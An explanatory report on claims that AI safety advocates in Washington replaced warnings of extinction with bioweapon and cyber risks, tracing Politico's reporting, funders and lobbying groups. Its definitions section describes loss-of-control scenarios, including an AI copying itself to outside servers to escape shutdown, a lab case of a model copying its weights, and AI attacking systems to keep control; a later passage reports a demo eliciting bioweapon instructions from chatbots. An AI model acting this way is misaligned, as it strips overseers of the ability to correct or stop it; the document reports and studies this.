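# Reports that AI safety advocates in Washington replaced talk of extinction with bioweapons and cyber risks

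## Extinction risk, catastrophic misuse and the groups that warn of them

Critics accuse groups that press Washington to regulate advanced artificial intelligence of no longer talking about human extinction and pitching Congress on bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. The critics cite a series of articles, mainly by the reporter Brendan Bordelon, that the American political news outlet Politico began publishing in October 2023.

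The charge matters because people draw two conclusions from it, and both fail if the advocates never stopped warning of extinction. Some conclude that the advocates are insincere, because they still fear extinction but have switched to arguments that persuade more people. Others conclude that the advocates have abandoned their case about extinction, so nobody needs to answer it any more.

AI safety advocates are people and groups who seek rules for advanced AI because they fear it could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about which catastrophe to fear and which rules to seek, and their terms are easy to confuse.

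### The risks and where they overlap

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all humans. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. His example from AI is a system with superhuman planning ability and goals that do not fully match ours. It treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, and people die because the system is indifferent to them.

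Existential risk includes extinction, but also a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have brought the term into this debate in 2002. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his definition, which covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". American law defines the term more narrowly. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, under which an existential risk is only the potential for human extinction. The Act classes lesser disasters that would set back civilisation worldwide as global catastrophic risks. An advocate who warns a Senate office of "existential risk" may therefore be thinking of a lasting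 tyranny, while a staffer who knows the statute takes the phrase to mean extinction. Anyone who counts how often advocates mention extinction has to decide whether to include that phrase.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists three conditions for it: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, tends to use them that way, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers to escape a shutdown. Researchers have seen a crude version of this in the laboratory, where a model copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that they had presented to it as its own.

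Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone. Some of the experts the report cites consider extinction plausible, while others think the whole loss-of-control scenario is implausible. Even people who take the scenario very seriously disagree about whether humanity would survive. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Will MacAskill put the chance that humanity survives this century after an AI takeover at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasoned that keeping some humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so a weak motive in a few AI systems would be enough. Another commenter replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

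Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. The standard example is someone without laboratory training who makes a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warning that AI's progress at tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

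Near-term harms, such as bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and lost jobs, come from AI already in use. One example is hiring software that marks down applicants from one racial group. Many of the critics Bordelon interviewed in 2023 had these harms in mind. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji worried in Bordelon's October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the opposite fear, long held by some safety advocates, that attention to everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation altogether.

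A bioweapon attack is more concrete than rule by machines, but it is not a near-term harm in this sense, so an advocate who switched from warning about extinction to warning about bioweapons would have done little to satisfy Raji.

An engineered pandemic fits two of these definitions at once. It is misuse if a terrorist cult makes the pathogen with an AI's help, and some advocates also see it as a way humanity could end. In his December 2023 article *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Bordelon reported that the most ardent believers in AI doom described a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity either of its own volition or through terrorists seeking bioweapons.

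Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that lays out how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. For engineered agents, he cites the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who call the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low" but do not rule it out, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. In a May 2025 study of extinction risk from AI, researchers at RAND, a policy think tank, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. They found, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that none of the three would plausibly kill everyone unless an actor intended it, and that even such an actor would face significant constraints. Actors with that aim are rare, though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to weaponise anthrax, hoped to kill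 everyone except its own members.

Two people can therefore give a senator the same briefing about AI and pathogens while worrying about different outcomes. A briefer who accepts Ord's figure is warning of extinction, while one who sides with Millett and Snyder-Beattie is warning of a very large number of deaths, which is reason enough for a law.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A gang that uses AI to write malicious code and extort a hospital is an ordinary security problem, but an attack that took down a national power grid would be catastrophic misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts cyberattacks under malicious use. It mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Its chapter on loss of control also discusses cyberattacks, because a system that could attack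 other computers might use that ability to stop people from regaining control. An attack that a person ordered is misuse, while one that an AI carried out unprompted is evidence about loss of control, even if the code is identical. Cyberattacks are less directly linked to extinction than pathogens are, and they were not among the three scenarios that RAND examined.

### The movement, its main funder and the 2023 statement

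Many of the advocates in Bordelon's articles belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It began at Oxford University, and its early adherents favoured projects such as buying mosquito nets, one of the cheapest ways to save lives. Longtermism, the view that the interests of people who do not yet exist should weigh heavily in present decisions, later led part of the movement to prioritise existential risks. Not everyone in EA works on AI, and many people who want strict rules for AI have no connection with the movement.

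The funder in these stories is Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly finance. It started as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so articles from 2023 and 2026 use different names for it.

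According to the announcement, the funder began supporting AI safety in 2015. It also describes biosecurity as a cause in its own right, judged by the same criteria as any other: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. Biosecurity could qualify for funding on those criteria even if chatbots did not exist, so a grant for pandemic work is weak evidence that somebody is disguising a fear of AI as something else.

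The best baseline for judging any later change is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The San Francisco nonprofit, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy some months earlier, wrote that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside two other risks of similar scale, pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was brief because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and the organisers wanted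 to make that easier.

The statement mentions pandemics as a comparison for the scale of the risk and does not claim that AI would cause one. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did make that connection in an email to CBS MoneyWatch about the many "pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reproduces his list, which included the use of AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. In the press release, he also named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks. Hendrycks was already talking about bioweapons when he issued the most famous warning about extinction, so a later mention of them by his center or its allies does not by itself show that they had changed their focus.

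### What "dropped" could mean

The charge can be read in at least three ways, and it could be true in one sense but false in another. Each reading would need different evidence to confirm it.

On the plainest reading of these reports, the same people who used to warn lawmakers of extinction stopped doing so and talked about bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. Showing this would require comparing what the same person or group told the same kind of audience before and after the change, such as Senate testimony from 2023 that mentions extinction and testimony from 2025 that does not. A single hearing in which a witness did not mention extinction would prove little, since witnesses answer the questions that senators ask.

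Soares gives an insider's account in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He describes years of watching friends and acquaintances in policy "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists", which he thinks is dishonest and likely to backfire. His account is good evidence that some advocates chose the topic for its appeal, but weaker evidence that they replaced talk of extinction with it, because he names nobody and does not say that these friends had ever spoken to Congress about extinction. He is also defending a rival strategy of speaking about extinction directly.

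Even proof that advocates replaced one argument with another would not establish their motive, since they might have changed their minds. Hutchinson believes that longtermists have moved away from extinction as their main concern over the last few years, partly because alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, looks more promising than it did. She suspects that fashion played a part too. But she describes a shift toward concern that a few people will use AI to seize extreme power, not toward bioweapons and cyber risks. MacAskill reported a similar pattern in a survey from a February 2026 meeting, where respondents ranked concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. The survey had only 16 respondents, so it is weak evidence. Still, if advocates had sincerely changed their minds in this way, one would expect them to warn Congress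 about concentration of power.

On the second reading, addition, advocates kept warning about extinction and added warnings about more concrete harms. Evidence for this would be both kinds of warning in the same letter or testimony, or in documents that one group gave lawmakers over the same months. Extinction might then make up a smaller share of what advocates say even if they mention it as often as before. This reading would be wrong if extinction still appeared in material for supporters but no longer in what congressional offices received.

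The third possibility is a division of labour, in which different groups made different arguments, each fairly steadily. An observer who met one group in 2023 and another in 2025 would then report a change although neither group had changed. If this happened, each group's arguments should be consistent over time and differ from those of other groups. Such differences are easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes how ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators to make videos about the danger that AI will kill people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist writes that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom. If he briefs Congress on pathogens, he is not abandoning a focus on extinction, which was never his main worry. Showing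 that the groups had agreed to split the work would take more evidence, such as a shared plan or instructions from a funder.

All three tests are harder to apply because lawmakers choose their own words. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a critic of the movement argues that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse what looked like science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the elastic phrase "AI safety", which let them talk about national security, cybersecurity and disinformation while keeping the people who feared extinction content. If that is right, a bill about bioweapons may reflect what its sponsor was comfortable saying and reveal very little about what advocates had told the sponsor's staff. The tests therefore need the advocates' own words to lawmakers, from testimony, letters and published proposals. Private meetings leave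 few such records, and advocates could have been blunter or more guarded in them than on paper.

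## What the Politico articles said

Politico does not appear to have reported, in this series or since, that AI safety advocates stopped warning of extinction and began warning of bioweapons and cyberattacks instead. That claim is an interpretation of the series. In 2023, Bordelon's sources mostly complained that the advocates talked so much about the end of humanity that Washington was neglecting near-term harms.

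### October 2023: fellows, grants and a licensing proposal

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023), Bordelon argued that Open Philanthropy had built a network of advisers who pressed policymakers to prioritize long-term threats to human survival.

The article focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Federal law allows this. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022, and he counted more than a dozen fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for advanced AI, had a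 fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Bordelon took much of this from biographies on Horizon's website. He also had photographs of at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, and a web page where Open Philanthropy said that fellows would help draft legislation. These sources are good evidence of who paid whom but much weaker evidence of what any fellow told a senator. Some offices described the fellows' roles as modest. Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow had little to do with AI policy and was mostly helping him with a commission on biotechnology.

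Bordelon also listed what Open Philanthropy had given to organisations that work on AI:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | What Bordelon reported about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | A grant for work on AI safety, according to Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Open Philanthropy supplies almost all of its funding |
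| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | A further grant |
| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Paid for the first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | The center later organised the statement on extinction |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | For research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | For biosecurity |

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both RAND grants at his discretion. Bordelon described him as a luminary of effective altruism. Matheny joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the AI company Anthropic in September 2023.

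The most direct evidence of lobbying was an email. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist whom Bordelon called a well-known effective altruist, sent a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

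Bordelon quoted very little of the proposal. He wrote that it aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, a phrase that could reflect fear of a rogue AI as well as fear of terrorists.

In September 2023 Alstott testified before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. According to Bordelon's October summary, he spoke about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". So a prominent member of the network was already presenting bioweapons to senators as part of the existential danger a month before the series began. This early overlap complicates the claim that bioweapons later replaced extinction.

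Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" bordering on fearmongering. He argued that Congress has a short attention span for technology, so advocates of rules may get only one chance, and he feared they would use it on the wrong problem. Hiday answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

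The second complaint was about licensing. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, argued that only a few companies could comply with a licensing regime, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, disagreed, saying that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Neither gave figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had tweeted in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

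The third complaint was about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

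Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe.

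Bordelon had found a document that slightly complicates these denials. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote in it that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That removes much of the alleged personal financial motive, but Stretton's objection also applies to a funder with strong views on policy and nothing to gain.

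The first retellings of the article did not mention a switch either. Four days after it appeared, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised it for Fortune readers as a story about covert influence and a push to focus on long-term risks. The summary did not mention biosecurity.

### December 2023: RAND and the culture clash

In mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised his findings and Hiday's reply that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. In a later letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee relied on Politico's report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations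 for some provisions.

Bordelon also had a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern about the think tank's work on AI. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reported on 18 December on his discussion of the story with a colleague. Bordelon, who had been following the advocates for months, said Open Philanthropy's money made it hard to find policy thinkers who would criticise the focus on existential risk on the record. He described think tanks "across the board" repeating that "Existential AI risk is the key problem of our time". This is his clearest statement of how he saw the advocates' message, and it is incompatible with the idea that they had already stopped talking about extinction.

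He was more cautious about their motives. He told Schreckinger that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in existential risk from AI. But he also said that one easy explanation for the focus on the end of civilisation was that tech interests were deliberately trying to distract policymakers from privacy, bias and copyright. The later charge is the opposite, that extinction is the real fear and advocates hide it behind a more presentable one.

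On 30 December Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which it also ran as *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*. Bordelon made a cultural argument, that effective altruists had arrived in a city used to small practical disputes and behaved more like religious converts than policy professionals. He relied less on documents this time and more on interviews, including with more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity. Several would speak only anonymously because groups linked to the movement fund their work and they feared losing the money. That reason is plausible, but anonymity prevents readers from checking who they were or what they had seen.

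Bioweapons feature much more prominently in this article than in the October one. Bordelon wrote that effective altruists were "particularly fixated" on the possibility that AI and gene synthesis tools could produce weapons that kill billions of people. He listed the policies they wanted, including limits on combining AI with biotechnology, and said that virtually all of them were meant to help align AI with human values. When Senator Rounds told reporters that the thought of a biological war kept him up at night, Bordelon described such a war as one of the movement's favourite doomsday scenarios.

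A remark by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former effective altruist, comes closest to supporting the charge. Hanson had heard rumours that the advocates "were having trouble getting through" because people found them arrogant and out of touch. "They weren't playing the usual games of asking for modest, concrete things", he said. Instead, he said, they were telling people that AI would kill everyone unless everything changed radically. An anonymous researcher said that scary hyperbole can impress a policymaker for two meetings, but the policymaker will forget it if nobody proposes something to do.

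Hanson was repeating rumours about people who were still talking about extinction. At most, his remark provides a motive for a later change of framing.

Bordelon also reported that in November Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit partly funded by a foundation that Elon Musk finances, approached Representative Ted Lieu at a Capitol Hill screening of the institute's short film about AI causing a nuclear holocaust. She urged him to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and warned that they would give bad actors powerful new capabilities. Her argument was about misuse, though the institute also warns of existential catastrophe. Lieu did not commit himself. He told Bordelon that he thought most people in the industry who warned of existential threats believed what they said, but he wondered why so few groups asked him to regulate biased facial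 recognition.

Other lawmakers were divided too. Schumer said some people at a Senate forum had dismissed the worst risks and others had not, and that "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". Senator Cory Booker said he was concerned about "existential things" but more struck by the AI that already sorts job applications. At an October hearing of a House Science subcommittee, Representative Valerie Foushee called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". She said lawmakers should not put them above "concrete, tangible concerns" such as equity, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation.

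Cybersecurity comes up only once in the two long 2023 articles, when Foushee lists it among the practical problems that talk of extinction was pushing aside. These articles therefore don't support the claim that safety advocates switched to talking about cyber risks, whatever support the series gives to the claim about bioweapons.

The dispute over the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also gives the charge little support. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked there, claimed that her superiors pressed staff to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, that it did not work on existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not paid it to do so. It had recently held one meeting on AI and biotechnology,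 which Open Philanthropy did not fund. If Connell was right, money pushed people who already worked on disease towards catastrophic risks, whereas the charge is that people worried about catastrophe moved towards disease.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Bordelon that focusing on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. He said people had also called the group's pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived. He acknowledged that experts disagree about existential risk from AI and said the arguments needed weighing. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, defended its sincerity more bluntly. He listed the beliefs that Bordelon seemed to belittle in a question: that pandemics can be bad, and that people are building digital minds that will become "scary powerful". Neither man denied that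 the movement was warning of existential risk.

### 2024: lobbyists on both sides

In early 2024, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported a change in how groups tried to get Washington to focus on existential risk. They had worked mostly through think tanks and fellowships until late 2023, when the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists. Each center spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Their money came partly from Open Philanthropy and from Lightspeed Grants, a fund backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

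Bordelon wrote that the groups were lobbying to protect humanity from "the alleged extinction risk" of AI. That phrase is his own, and the language he quoted from the groups is milder. The Center for AI Policy wanted developers to be liable for "severe harms", permits for "high-risk" systems, and a power to pause projects in a clear emergency. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, replied by email that AI's risks remained neglected and that development was in danger of outpacing efforts to address them. Legislative proposals usually name harms and powers without the fears behind them, and the Center for AI Safety had issued its public statement on extinction less than a year earlier, so the milder language is weak evidence that the groups had softened their message for Congress.

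In spring 2024, Bordelon reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose campaign against strict safety rules, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger and argued that such rules would hand America's lead to China.

In this article, Bordelon wrote that the campaign had already led key members of Congress to retreat from some of their more worried statements. Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before, was now co-chair of the House task force on AI. He said that being scared of the most advanced models was not enough to justify a law, and that he wanted to hear which specific danger a law was meant to prevent. The task force's chair, Representative Jay Obernolte, rejected licensing. He accepted that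 AI could do serious damage, but said this did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

The industry campaign may not be the only cause of this. Lieu had already told Bordelon in November 2023 that he was unsure about the threats the Future of Life Institute described.

His question suggests how the charge could have grown out of the series, although the order of events does not support it. A lawmaker who asks advocates to name a specific harm gives them a strong reason to talk about pathogens. Combined with Hanson's rumour, RAND's biosecurity grant and Rounds's worry about biological war, this looks like a tactical retreat from talk of extinction. But the grant, Alstott's testimony and Rounds's remark all date from 2023, when Bordelon was reporting that the advocates talked about extinction constantly.

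### What effective altruists objected to

Supporters of the movement discussed the articles online and disliked much of them. One complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. That criticism is fair to the tone of the October article but less fair to his coverage as a whole, because on 3 December 2023 he also reported that tech giants such as Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staffers on AI.

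Other readers thought that Bordelon held critics to a lower standard than defenders. Venkatasubramanian had asked what claims of long-term risk were based on and how likely they were to come true, and readers pointed out that the movement had written about those questions at great length. Another reader was frustrated that Bordelon answered Levine's argument about licensing only by saying that many experts disputed it. Bordelon did then give a reason, that limits on who may build risky AI would favour today's leaders, but he did not test either side's prediction.

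Some supporters took the reporting more seriously. One thought it reasonable to raise Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties to AI companies, but doubted that Horizon was unusually risky by Washington's standards. After the spring 2024 article, another conceded that safety advocates had not been clear or convincing enough about existential risks. He or she urged them to be pragmatic and to avoid both alarmism and vagueness. A sympathiser was still recommending a change of framing more than six months after the series began.

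## What advocates told Washington from 2023 to 2026

Nobody appears to have counted how often advocates pitched Congress on extinction versus bioweapons or cyberattacks. The nearest figure is a count of lobbyists, which does not cover what they said. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, and that the vast majority represented corporate interests.

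The record of what each group said is uneven. Accounts of private meetings come mostly from the groups themselves, often in statements to possible donors. Some of the most vivid stories come from people who thought their colleagues were saying the wrong thing.

### Evidence of a turn to concrete harms

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht says advocates fitted their arguments to their listeners from the start. In 2023, he writes, they talked to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big tech. He names no group or meeting. He dates this practice to the year of Bordelon's first articles, so his account does not describe a later retreat from talk of extinction. The argument for liberals also had nothing to do with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

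By 2025 Leicht saw a growing consensus that advocates should learn "to speak Republican", perhaps by renaming AI safety "AI security". He expected this to fail. He wrote that a head of AI security who still came to Congress to argue for limits on open-source models and warn about loss of control would look a lot like the head of AI safety from previous years.

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes advocates who held back more than that. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from mid-2025, he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at nearly everything) wiping out humanity,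 and that this could start in as little as three years. In the supplement to his book, Soares tells what seems to be the same story, but there the guests bring up AI-assisted terrorists. The details may therefore be unreliable, and he doesn't say what those guests had told politicians before.

Soares also advised friends who were drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction. The bill ended up requiring little more than annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial. Soares instead concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry because nobody had told them what it was for. This is fairly direct evidence that advocates chose a milder message, but in Sacramento rather than Washington.

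TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, published in early 2026, describes an app that appeared to get older chatbots from Google and Anthropic to give instructions for making biological weapons. The nonprofit CivAI gave about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. One of its founders said senior staff in one office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had recently assured them that guardrails prevented this.

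TIME's reporter saw the app run but could not tell whether its instructions would work. CivAI said outside biologists had found them largely correct. Google said it could not verify the research. Anthropic had tested the Claude model involved and placed it below the company's threshold for danger.

CivAI said it wanted policymakers to take AI more seriously in general, so its bioweapon demonstration was partly meant to show how capable the models are. TIME's account doesn't suggest that CivAI had previously warned the same offices about extinction. The demonstrations fit better with different groups raising different risks than with advocates replacing one risk with another.

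According to the head of a European think tank, about ten civil society organisations that privately believe in existential risk named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks, in a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. The think tank refused to sign and sent its own submission. People who fear extinction evidently sometimes leave it out of official documents, but these organisations did not replace it with another risk, and they were not addressing Congress.

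A May 2026 letter to President Trump, organised by the conservative group Humans First, looks more like what the critics describe. Axios reported that more than 60 of his allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. They warned that such systems can already, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The passages Axios quoted do not mention extinction.

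Humans First also has roots in the safety movement. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement on extinction, and its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March 2026 it was still bringing left and right together in a New York church hall, but a month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued that an authentic movement's ideology cannot be changed, and claimed that someone had packaged the group to sell regulation to conservatives.

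Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. Bannon had spent more than a year warning his audience about lost jobs. Neither seems to have lobbied on extinction before taking up these concerns.

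The letter's demand for government approval resembles the licensing that some advocates sought in 2023, as Schachtel's theory would predict. But the resemblance does not show that the center or its funder was behind the letter. On this evidence, Humans First is a new group with a new argument and audience.

### Groups that kept warning of catastrophe

The Center for AI Policy existed to lobby Congress and published the bill it wanted, so its message is easier to check than most. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 that it had held 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. It worried most about bioweapons, intelligence explosions (in which AI rapidly improves itself) and gradual disempowerment (in which people slowly lose control of their own societies).

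Its staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. To attract others, they held panels on subjects such as AI and music. Green-Lowe was startled by how many congressional staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. That is hard to reconcile with the impression Bordelon's 2023 articles can give that advocates had filled Washington with talk of doom.

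The center toned down its proposed remedy. When its staff talked about a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they talked about mandatory security audits, they were invited back to meet more senior people. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better, if anyone could enact and enforce it, but saw no way to help make that happen. The center's model bill, first published in April 2024, would create a small government office that could block a new AI system if it was not satisfied with the audit. A year later, the center revised the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

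The bill also included emergency powers to act against an AI system that was escaping human control, which suggests the group was still concerned about loss of control as well as terrorism.

Green-Lowe had good reason to stress the dangers that effective altruists care about, because he was asking them for money with 30 days left before the center would have to close. He also doesn't quote anything his staff said in a meeting. But the center had put the emergency powers in a bill it wrote for Congress, which supports his account that it warned about bioweapons in addition to loss of control, rather than instead of it.

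Advocates' limited support for a 2024 bill makes a general switch to bioweapons look unlikely. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act proposed $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that terrorists could not use AI to design a weapon and then order it by post. Green-Lowe considered it probably the second most important bill on AI and biological risk that year, but his center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. If the rest of the movement had made bioweapons its new pitch to Congress, endorsing this bill would have been an easy way to promote that pitch.

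Lawmakers did concentrate on misuse. In April 2024 Senator Romney and three colleagues published a framework for AI legislation, which they turned into a bill that December. It covered the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction but, as Green-Lowe complained, did not address AI whose goals conflict with human values. Congress also spent much of two years producing two non-binding reports on AI. By Green-Lowe's account, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which were cited to dismiss existential risks as unsupported by rigorous evidence. Anyone who inferred the advocates' message from these documents would think they had stopped raising any risk except weapons.

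ControlAI is blunter than the Center for AI Policy was. The nonprofit says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 people in Congress, counting both members and staff, on the extinction risk from superintelligent AI and the need to prohibit its development worldwide. ControlAI (2026) reported briefing more than 90 congressional offices by March and said it informed lawmakers "without mincing words". It does not support policies that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

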